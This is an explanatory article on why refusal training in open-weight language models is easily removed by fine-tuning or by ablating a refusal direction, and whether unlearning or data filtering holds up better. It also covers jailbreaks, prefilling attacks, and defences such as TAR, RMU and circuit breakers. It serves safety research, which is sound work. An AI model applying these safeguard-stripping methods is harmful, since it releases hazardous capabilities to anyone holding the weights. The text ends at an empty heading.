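# Tamper resistance of refusal behavior versus tamper resistance of removed knowledge

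## What a refusal safeguard and a knowledge safeguard each protect

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up facts and skills, including some its developer would rather it did not have. Fine-tuning, which comes later, is further training on a chosen, usually small, dataset. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them.

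Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and OpenAI with gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls models with published weights open-weight models. People who could not afford to train such a model can study it and adapt it, for instance to a language that commercial products support poorly. According to the report, the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed models.

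A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its controls. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and fix a flaw for every user at once. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that moderation, monitoring and access controls no longer apply once the weights are open. The model runs on the user's own machine, where the developer cannot see it. A hosting site can delete its copy but not the copies people have already saved, and nobody has to install the developer's corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as an international concern because the risks spread irreversibly and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would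 be in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open model.

Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the person holding them can change. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) to defeat a safeguard. A developer who expects tampering can try to make the model either unwilling or unable to help with something dangerous.

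### Three states of a model

If someone asks a model a question whose answer would help build a biological weapon and gets nothing useful back, the model might be in any of three quite different conditions.

A refusal safeguard is training that makes a model decline harmful requests it may be able to answer. This training acts on the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do with an ability, rather than on whether it has the ability.

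A model may have learned an answer in pretraining that the developer later suppressed. Developers usually do this through unlearning, which is further training to suppress or remove chosen knowledge. The developer picks a forget domain, the knowledge to target, and a retain domain, the knowledge to leave intact, and trains the model to do badly on the forget domain while still doing well on the retain domain.

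Or the model may never have learned the answer, because the developer used data filtering to remove text on the subject before pretraining. Unlearning and data filtering are both knowledge safeguards, since both are meant to leave the model without specified hazardous knowledge.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, defines the ideal result as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. It separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that only restrict the model's output and accept that the knowledge may remain. It also reports growing evidence that many removal methods work like suppression in practice.

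Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition, with a harmless example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dated from 1949, and imagine training and then unlearning a model in each world. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the two sets of weights should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the unlearning procedure, removal requires

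*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, which is why the example turns on a single year. It is a demanding test, and a model can fail it while giving wrong answers to every direct question about the date.

That gap matters because unlearning was supposed to keep a model safe even after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model is inherently safer than one trained to refuse, because a jailbreak cannot extract hazardous knowledge that the model no longer has. This argument holds only if the knowledge has been removed, not just made hard to reach.

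### Willingness times knowledge

A simple product keeps the two safeguards apart:

**chance of a useful harmful answer = chance of complying × chance of being right when complying**

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that a model gives useful information when it is both willing and able to. A refusal safeguard reduces the model's willingness, while removing knowledge reduces its ability. Either safeguard is enough on its own if it keeps willingness or ability near zero, but an attacker needs to raise only the one it reduced.

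The numbers below are invented. They describe three models given the same hard question, before and after an attacker fine-tunes each one by the same small amount. The second and third models have no refusal training, so that refusals don't confound the comparison.

| State of the model | Before tampering | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Knows and declines | 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 | 0.95 × 0.78 = 0.741 |
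| Knowledge suppressed after training | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048 | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 |
| Knowledge never learned | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048 | 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 |

The refusing model looks like the safest of the three before tampering but is the most dangerous afterwards. Its chance of giving a useful answer is about 46 times higher after the attack, which only had to change the refusal behavior because the model already had the knowledge. The suppressed model and the model that never learned the material are indistinguishable until someone attacks them. The attack then recovers most of the suppressed model's knowledge but barely improves the other model's answers, though an attacker with enough of the right text could keep training that model and raise its chance of a useful answer above 0.08.

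The middle row is based on the empirical claim that suppression leaves the knowledge largely intact. Much of the disagreement about unlearning is about whether real unlearned models fit the middle row or the bottom one.

### Elicitation and reteaching

The jump from 0.05 to 0.70 in the middle row is elicitation, which brings out knowledge still in the weights, while the slow climb in the bottom row is reteaching, which supplies knowledge the weights lack. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this difference matters for misuse because eliciting a latent capability may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources can do it. Teaching a new capability takes more information, and the amount needed is more predictable. Yet elicitation and reteaching can start from the same test score, since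 a hidden capability may look exactly like an absent one.

Their proposal is to measure how much a model takes in during fine-tuning. Go through the *n* training examples in order and, just before the model trains on each, record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to correct its prediction. Add these up. Then subtract what the finished model would still need for *n* fresh examples of the same kind:

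EDL = Σ ℓ(*θ*ᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n* · *L*(*θ*\*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example *i*, with input *x*ᵢ and correct answer *y*ᵢ, under the weights as they stood before that example, and *L*(*θ*\*) is the final model's average loss on new data. The remainder, called the excess description length, is the predictive information that training moved from the dataset into the weights. It excludes memorization, so training on random labels gives a value near zero, because nothing in them helps predict the next example. The measure suits skills and patterns better than isolated facts, which make up a good part of hazardous knowledge.

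A harmless example comes from biology. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Lu et al., 2026) fine-tuned a model on entries from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do, and tracked its answers on 379 terms left out of the training data. After 20 passes through the data, the model had gone from wrong to right on 22 of them (5.8%), mostly terms of which the original model already showed latent knowledge. It made almost no progress on terms without such latent knowledge. Fine-tuning on some facts did little to teach the model unrelated facts that it had never absorbed.

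If a model still has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it, an attacker can train it to comply without understanding the subject, using data that contains no dangerous facts. Restoring removed knowledge is harder because the attacker must find the missing material, tell good sources from bad, and gather enough for training to work. Someone who can do all that already has much of what the model was supposed to provide.

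Experiments do not always show which of the two has happened. A relearning attack fine-tunes a model to try to bring back knowledge that was removed or suppressed. If the model's score then rises, either explanation is possible, especially if the training data contained the answers. Deeb and Roger avoid this ambiguity by scoring the attacked model only on facts that were not in the attack's training data.

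### How researchers score compliance

The standard measure of compliance in this literature is StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues built because earlier measures overstated how well attacks worked. An earlier team had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the model did not refuse, but its replies were generally too empty or incoherent to be useful.

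StrongREJECT consists of 313 forbidden requests and an automated grader, itself a language model, which reads each reply and assigns

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The StrongREJECT grader records "refused" as 0 or 1 and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply that agrees to help but then gives nonsense. Any other reply scores the average of its two ratings, so 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness gives 0.625. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human raters and found that searching replies for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by about 0.01.

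The StrongREJECT score mixes both factors of the product, but in practice it mostly tracks the first. Its questions were chosen so that a person with internet access could answer them well within an hour and a moderately capable model could handle them. A model missing much of its virology knowledge could still do very well on them. So a high score after tampering shows that the refusals have gone, but it is little evidence of whether a knowledge safeguard has held.

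### How researchers score knowledge

The usual test for knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Experts wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions about material that precedes, is closely related to or is a component of truly hazardous knowledge, so that publishing the test would not reveal the hazardous knowledge itself. The test is a proxy, and Li and colleagues draw conclusions only from low scores. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together.

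On multiple-choice questions, testers commonly take the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so they get an answer even from a model that tends to refuse. With four options, a model without the relevant knowledge should be right 25% of the time. If a model has the knowledge to answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 62.5% means that it has the knowledge to answer half.

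Models can sometimes guess better than chance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, all three picked the right answer to the same 405 questions, 31.8% of the test. For a score of 46%, the formula would imply that the model knew 28% of the material, when it might only have exploited the extra care test writers take over correct answers.

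O'Brien and colleagues therefore set those questions aside and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. One of their models with no safeguard scored 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the robust ones. They also made a version of the test that doesn't show the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scores from the full test, the robust subset and this last version are not interchangeable.

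Low scores can also mislead. Qi and colleagues tested a model protected with TAR, a method that trains a safeguard to survive fine-tuning. The model scored about 25%, which is chance, in the standard format. When they asked the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and read its full replies, accuracy rose above 45% with no change to the weights. A model can score at chance because it lacks the knowledge or because the knowledge is suppressed, and one result in one format cannot distinguish between the two.

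### Why the model has to survive the attack

Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can also damage its general ability. In *TamperBench*, a benchmark of tampering attacks, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than a tenth of its original value. When they searched only for the attack that produced the highest StrongREJECT score, Qwen3-8B looked thoroughly harmful, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Their rule would have required a score of at least about 53%.

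An attack like that raises one factor in the product, the chance that the model complies, but may greatly lower the other, the chance that its answer is right. The grader's score can fail to reflect this damage, because it measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Hossain and colleagues concede that keeping general ability may not be a requirement for every attack, and someone who wants only crude abuse from a model may not care about it. But a model that has lost most of its competence is of little use to anyone who wants expert help. Defenders also have to preserve ability, because nobody would use a model whose knowledge safeguard had ruined its performance in the retain domain.

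Researchers hold four views of these safeguards. The first is that refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in place, so a little fine-tuning can release it. The second, which motivates methods such as TAR, is that the right training can make either safeguard durable. Deeb and Roger's results support the third, that unlearning is close to refusal training because it mostly hides the knowledge it is meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues defend the fourth, that knowledge a model never learned is much harder to restore.

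## The view that refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in place

A jailbreak does not change a model's weights. If rewording a request gets a model to explain something it has just refused to explain, the model must already have known the answer, unless the new wording contained it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, took such results as tentative support for the idea that safety training changes which abilities a model uses but not the abilities themselves.

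Refusal training has to leave the knowledge usable for harmless requests, because the chemistry in a dangerous answer is mostly the chemistry that a student needs, and developers want students to get good answers. The training also relies on some of that knowledge, since a model without any knowledge of nerve agents would have trouble recognizing a request for one. It adds a rule about when to answer. People who hold the weights can probably remove that rule from any open-weight model, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI.

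### Why a few examples are enough

A model learns how to answer harmful requests during pretraining, as part of learning to predict text. Safety training then teaches it to decline requests that look harmful. An attacker can undo this by fine-tuning the model on examples in which an assistant complies with such requests. The examples may cover different subjects, but they all show compliance, so the model also starts complying with requests on subjects they didn't cover. It answers those requests using what it learned in pretraining, so the fine-tuning only has to teach it to stop declining.

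A toy calculation makes this more concrete. The numbers are invented, but they match the refusing model in the earlier table. Let *p* be the chance that the model complies with a request, and suppose that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *r* · *h*

The left side is the log-odds of complying. On the right, *h* is the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, from 0 to 1; *a* is the model's general tendency to answer; and *r* is the weight safety training gave to harm. With *a* = 2.9 and *r* = 6.8, the model complies with 95% of harmless requests and 2% of the most harmful ones. If an attacker's examples bring *r* down to 0, it complies with 95% of both. Because the same *r* applies to harmful requests on every subject, changing that one number raises compliance with all of them.

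Harmless training data can do some of the same damage. It contains no harmful requests, so it doesn't directly train the model to change *r*. But it usually consists of an assistant answering one request after another, which raises *a*. If *a* rises from 2.9 to 5.9, compliance with harmless requests increases only from 95% to 99.7%, while compliance with the most harmful ones increases from 2% to 29%.

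The harmless data works more slowly, though. In standard training, each example raises the log-odds of answering in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already answers the request. For a harmless request that the model answers 95% of the time, 1 − *p* is 0.05. For a harmful request that it answers 2% of the time, 1 − *p* is 0.98, so the push is about twenty times as strong.

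Real models have billions of weights, and their refusals don't depend on a single coefficient. Still, the calculation shows why restoring missing facts is a different problem. Changing one number can't supply all the facts a model lacks. The model has to get each fact from somewhere, and as Lu et al. found with gene terms, learning some of them does little to restore the rest.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

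Jain and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. They trained one to count how often a chosen letter appears in a string, almost always the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In the most extreme version, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. It then failed on strings without that pattern and seemed to have lost its old skill. But when they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the old skill came back and the new one got worse. They could also still read the number of *a*s from the model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to do this. They called the small computation added by fine-tuning a wrapper.

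This result held best at a low learning rate, which is common in fine-tuning and changes the weights only slightly at each training step. At a higher rate, the probe recovered less of the old ability when that ability was of little real use for the new task. So fine-tuning can damage an ability, even if it usually doesn't.

Their second experiment is closer to refusal. They trained small models to write simple children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then fine-tuned them to bring the twists back. They also trained a control model on stories without twists and then taught it to write them. The table below shows the share of stories with a twist during that last round of training. It covers only the suppression method that reduced twists to the control model's level, because the other methods left so many twists that their later scores are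 hard to interpret.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models' first scores were indistinguishable. After 300 steps, the two models that had once written twists scored far higher than the control, which needed about ten times as much training to catch up. This comparison with a proper control measures the difference between elicitation and reteaching. The gap at 30 steps was modest, probably because a model never trained on twists has still learned a good deal about characters and endings. The models were also tiny, and the behavior they had learned to avoid was harmless.

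Later researchers found that refusals in full-sized chat models are just as easy to remove. Qi and colleagues, reviewing this work in 2024, wrote that a few steps of fine-tuning or pruning some of the model's neurons could trivially remove them. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

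### Ten harmful examples, and harmless ones

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that about ten harmful examples were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service without access to its weights. It also reported a result that few people had expected. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened refusals too, "though to a lesser extent", as the toy calculation would suggest.

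Jain and colleagues drew the same warning from their work on wrappers. Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task could accidentally remove its safety training. Suppose a company adapts an open-weight model to answer questions about its products. Even if the company uses no dangerous text, its chatbot may refuse less often than the original model did. The original developer's safety test results no longer apply to the chatbot, so the company has to test it again.

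Fine-tuning on benign data is also better evidence that the ability is intact than fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples. Harmless data can't teach a model how to make a weapon, so if the model gives accurate harmful answers afterwards, it must have had the knowledge already.

Resistance to hostile prompts does not protect a model from this kind of change either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found it potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The center cautioned that it had tested only prompts, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

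### The first few tokens

In 2024, researchers began to find out where in a model's behavior the refusal sits. A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply) = P(*y*₁) · P(*y*₂ | *y*₁) · P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂) · …

where *y*₁ is the first token, *y*₂ the second, and so on, all given the user's request. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Gemma and Llama-2 models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the first few factors.

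Safety training can produce refusals by making their opening words likely, while leaving the rest of the model's behavior nearly unchanged. Pretraining data contains many refusals, so a pretrained model is already likely to continue an apology and "I can't" with more refusal. But safety training has hardly changed how the model continues a reply that opens with agreement, so after such an opening it goes on to comply. An attacker's examples therefore only have to change how replies begin.

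As a remedy, the same paper proposed a form of fine-tuning that keeps the probabilities of the early tokens close to their original values. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could require its customers to use this method, but someone who has the weights can train without it.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the shallowness of refusal comes partly from the usual way of training. The paper used direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, but presented the training material in stages. It then measured how strongly the standard and staged versions suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Total suppression was about three times as great in the staged version. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training, so even standard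 training had some effect that deep. The staged models also held up better when an attacker supplied the opening words of the reply. But that attack works through the prompt, so resisting it doesn't guarantee that the deeper refusal would survive fine-tuning.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined a model's activations while it writes a harmful reply. If the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted into the reply, the activations at that point clearly indicate that the text is harmful, and this signal gets stronger as the reply gets longer. The activations at the reply's own tokens show it much less clearly. So a model's activations can still encode that the text is harmful long after the model has stopped acting on that information. In the toy calculation, this means *h* is still present but *r* no longer has its effect.

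### One direction or several

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, compared the average point for requests that call for refusal with the average point for requests that don't, and took the direction from one to the other. When the researchers erased this direction from the activations of chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, the models largely lost the ability to refuse. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions too. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

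This is the most extreme version of the claim that refusal is a small addition to a large ability, and researchers have since qualified it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger and colleagues, searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for other directions that control refusal. In all of them it found regions of up to five dimensions, which it calls cones, where any direction controls refusal.

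*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds. Some were about safety, while in others the model declined because it couldn't do the task or the request was too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals lay closer to one another than to the rest. Pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more of the requests it should refuse and also more of those it should answer. The paper attributes this to a core that all refusals share, and says that parts specific to each kind shape how the model words the refusal. Erasing directions instead of adding them left some components of refusal in place.

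So describing refusal as "a single direction" is too simple, and erasing one direction may not remove every refusal. But five dimensions out of thousands is still very few, and an attacker who fine-tunes a model doesn't need to find the directions, because training will adjust whichever ones matter.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) reviews, found one direction in a model's activations for judging that a request is harmful and another for refusing it. Under some jailbreaks, the model stops refusing while its activations still mark the request as harmful. Because an attacker can break the link between recognizing harm and refusing, a model that recognizes harm well is not necessarily harder to attack.

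### Release or teaching

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful requests and answers also exposes it to harmful text, so a skeptic can object that the model learned its new answers from the attack. This is hard to believe when the attack uses only ten examples, since ten replies can't contain the answers to the 313 varied questions in StrongREJECT. It becomes a serious possibility with thousands of examples from the same field as the test questions.

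An attack that carries no content can settle whether refusal training leaves the ability in place. Erasing a direction comes very close to this. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, roughly as much as three pages of plain text. Those numbers come from comparing requests with other requests, without any answers, so if the model can explain virology afterwards, it didn't learn it from them.

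If the attack does use harmful content, researchers can run the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the ability, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists. If this control model improves just as fast, the improvement comes from the examples. Scoring only facts that the attack's data left out, as Deeb and Roger did, is a similar check that doesn't need a second model.

The choice of metric also matters, because ten examples might teach a model only to sound confident, which can be enough for a high StrongREJECT score. A knowledge test given before and after the attack would detect this. Compliance should jump in either case, but accuracy should rise only if the attack taught the model something rather than releasing an ability it already had.

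That comparison is fair only if refusals don't lower the first score. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that making Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answer WMDP questions with a letter suppresses their refusal, which offers some reassurance that the comparison is fair.

Abilities that a model has only in pieces are harder cases. The model may know every step of a procedure without ever having seen the steps in order, and a few worked examples could supply the order. Those examples would partly release an existing ability and partly teach a new one. The control model in the twist experiment may have been in this position, since it had the components of a twist but had never seen one. The case for an intact ability is strongest for questions that the pretrained model could already answer, and weaker for long tasks that the model never managed before refusal training.

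### Removed refusals as a product

By 2026, removing refusals had become routine. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan, counted over 6,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed with one popular method of editing weights, up from about 600 in 2024. Many of these models may have few users, so the count is better evidence of how easy they are to make than of how much harm they do. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times, described how reporters removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused.

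Companies have begun to sell models with safeguards removed. Wright (2026) reported in Gizmodo, in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, that a California startup had launched a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model then about a month old, without many of its usual safeguards. The startup advertises it for offensive security work that other models decline, and says the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Some of the demand comes from developers whose harmless questions about biology or computer security other models had refused to answer.

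The startup also says that it changed nothing else, so the model keeps all of its original reasoning and coding ability. We would expect this if refusal were a thin layer over an intact ability, but the startup is describing a product it sells. GLM-5.3 is also an easy case because its safeguards were already weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques. The Llama 3.3 result is stronger evidence because Meta had put real effort into that model's refusals. Meta declined to comment on the Financial Times investigation. Google, which also had a model featured in the investigation, called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

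## The view that training can make either safeguard durable

In ordinary refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining and checks that it declines, but doesn't train the refusal to survive an attack on the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that open-weight models often carry safeguards designed for models that a company hosts. If that is why refusal is fragile, developers could make surviving an attack part of the training. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behavior, and some may be much harder to move away from than others.

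Tamirisa and colleagues make a fairly modest claim, since they assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but has only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. Someone with a large share of the computing power needed for pretraining could train their own model without safeguards, so the defender only has to make tampering require a lot of computing power. They also give a legal reason for trying, which is that developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and could be liable if anyone can easily turn their model to dangerous uses.

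### How TAR simulates an attack

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Score the attacked copy on the behavior that the safeguard should preserve.
3. Find the small change to the copy that would most improve its score.
4. Apply that change to the original weights, together with a second change that protects the model's ability in the retain domain, and discard the copy.

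In symbols, TAR looks for weights *θ* that minimize

λ₁ · E[ *L*_TR(attack(*θ*)) ] + λ₂ · *L*_retain(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and *L*_TR is low when the attacked model still behaves as the developer wants. E is the average over the attacks in the training set, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between durability and ordinary ability.

The fourth step uses an approximation. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(*θ*) = *θ* + Δ, and ignores how Δ would change with the original weights. An exact calculation would trace how each change to those weights alters the whole simulated attack, which would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

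Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, its safeguard works whenever *w* is at least 2, and an attack subtracts 3 from *w*. Ordinary training can stop at 2, and the attack then takes *w* to −1. TAR scores the model at *w* − 3, so it trains until *w* reaches 5, and the same attack leaves *w* at 2. An attack that subtracts 6 would still break the safeguard.

The strength of the simulated attack also matters for real weights, which don't move along a line. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, the protection lasted longer against a real attack. In one biology test, the attacker's loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps, far more than the 64 steps of the longest simulated attack. Against an older unlearning method, the same attack needed fewer than 20 steps to lower the loss to the range where the knowledge came back.

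### Two ways to score the attacked model

The loop is the same whether TAR protects refusal or a knowledge safeguard. Only *L*_TR changes.

For refusal, each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, *y*⁺, and a harmful answer, *y*⁻. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the copy on the harmful answers. TAR then applies the loss from direct preference optimization to the attacked copy:

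*L*_TR = −log σ( β · [ log(π′(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π′(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

π′ is the probability that the attacked copy assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it. β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low if, after training on the harmful answer, the copy still favors the refusal more than the reference model does. The loss is about 0.05 when the quantity inside σ is 3 and about 3.05 when it is −3.

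For knowledge, TAR wants the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about forget-domain text:

*L*_TR = Σ *p*′(*v*) · log *p*′(*v*)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *p*′(*v*) is the probability that the attacked copy assigns to *v* as the next token. The loss is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so it is lowest when every token is equally likely. If the forget domain were European geography, the ideal attacked model would assign the same probability to "Paris", "Tuesday" and "of" after "The capital of France is".

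Tamirisa and colleagues tried training the model to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss then fell and stayed low, so an attacker would only have had to keep going. Maximizing entropy eventually kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

The knowledge objective is probably easier to meet than the refusal objective. To meet the refusal objective, a model must still write fluent text after the attack and rank one fluent reply above another, whereas it can meet the knowledge objective while producing garbage. A defense can therefore meet the knowledge objective by making the model useless when someone fine-tunes it on the forget domain. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR kept the forget-domain score low after an attack, the retain-domain score was low too. They consider keeping the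 model useful to be the attacker's problem, but an honest user whose data happened to include some forget-domain text would have the same problem.

### TAR's results for each goal

Tamirisa and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The knowledge rows below give accuracy on the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The refusal row gives the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, averaged over five fine-tuning attacks. The comparison model has no knowledge safeguard in the first three rows and ordinary refusal training in the last.

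| What TAR protected | Comparison model after attack | TAR after attack | Ability before attack, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |
| Refusal | 72.5% | 63.9% | 8.1 and 6.3 out of 10 |

The biology result is large. The unprotected model scored 45.5 points above chance and the attacked TAR model only 10.2. The simulated attacks deserve most of the credit, because the same initial safeguard without them let the score climb from 27.3% to 61.6%. The refusal result is small: nearly two-thirds of jailbreaks still succeeded after tampering. (The paper's running text puts TAR at 61.7%, slightly better than its table.)

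Part of the gap between knowledge and refusal may come from unequal training effort. Tamirisa and colleagues gave the knowledge version 750 rounds of training and the refusal version only 100. They had also put more work into the simulated attacks for the knowledge version. When a two-stage attack broke an early biology model, they added it to the simulated attacks and retrained. The average score after tampering fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the score after the two-stage attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Similar effort might have made refusal more durable too.

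Both versions lost a good deal of ability. The knowledge version lost an average of 10.6 percentage points on subjects it was supposed to retain. Fine-tuning the biology model for harmless purposes still worked. Training it on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its WMDP-Bio score by only 2.

### What RMU and circuit breaking change

Two simpler defenses use nearly the same technique for different goals. Both alter a model's activations without simulating fine-tuning.

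Li and colleagues built Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, to remove hazardous knowledge. It trains the model so that its activations on forget-domain text move toward a random vector that has nothing to do with the text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop harmful replies, whatever prompt had produced them. Their method, circuit breaking, moves the activations on harmful text away from where they used to be. The two losses are

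RMU: ‖ *h*(*x*) − α · *u* ‖

circuit breaking: max(0, cos(*h*(*x*), *h*₀(*x*)))

where *h*(*x*) is the activation on text *x* in the model under training, *h*₀(*x*) is the original model's activation on the same text, *u* is a fixed random direction and α is a large number. RMU gives all forget-domain text the same meaningless destination. Circuit breaking has no fixed destination and only requires the new activation to be at right angles to the old one, or further away. If the original activation were (3, 4), then (4, −3) would bring the loss to zero, and so would many other points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Both methods add a term that keeps activations on harmless text close to the original.

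The methods also use different training text: RMU uses documents about a subject, while circuit breaking uses harmful replies. Zou and colleagues often removed the request that came before the reply because, with the request included, the model might refuse and never produce the activations they wanted to change. Circuit breaking is therefore a backup to refusal for when the model has already begun to comply.

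It worked very well against prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate across a range of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model lost almost no ability. When the attacker supplied the opening words of the reply, success fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. It also resisted an attack on the model's activations, where success fell from 91.2% to 8.7%.

Neither method withstood fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues found that after tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on the circuit-broken model and 72.5% of the time on the model with ordinary refusal training. The RMU model's biology score rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But Li and colleagues presented RMU mainly as a tool for companies that host their own models, so the result does not quite contradict their claims. Those companies could apply RMU after a customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model.

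### Practicing the removal of refusal

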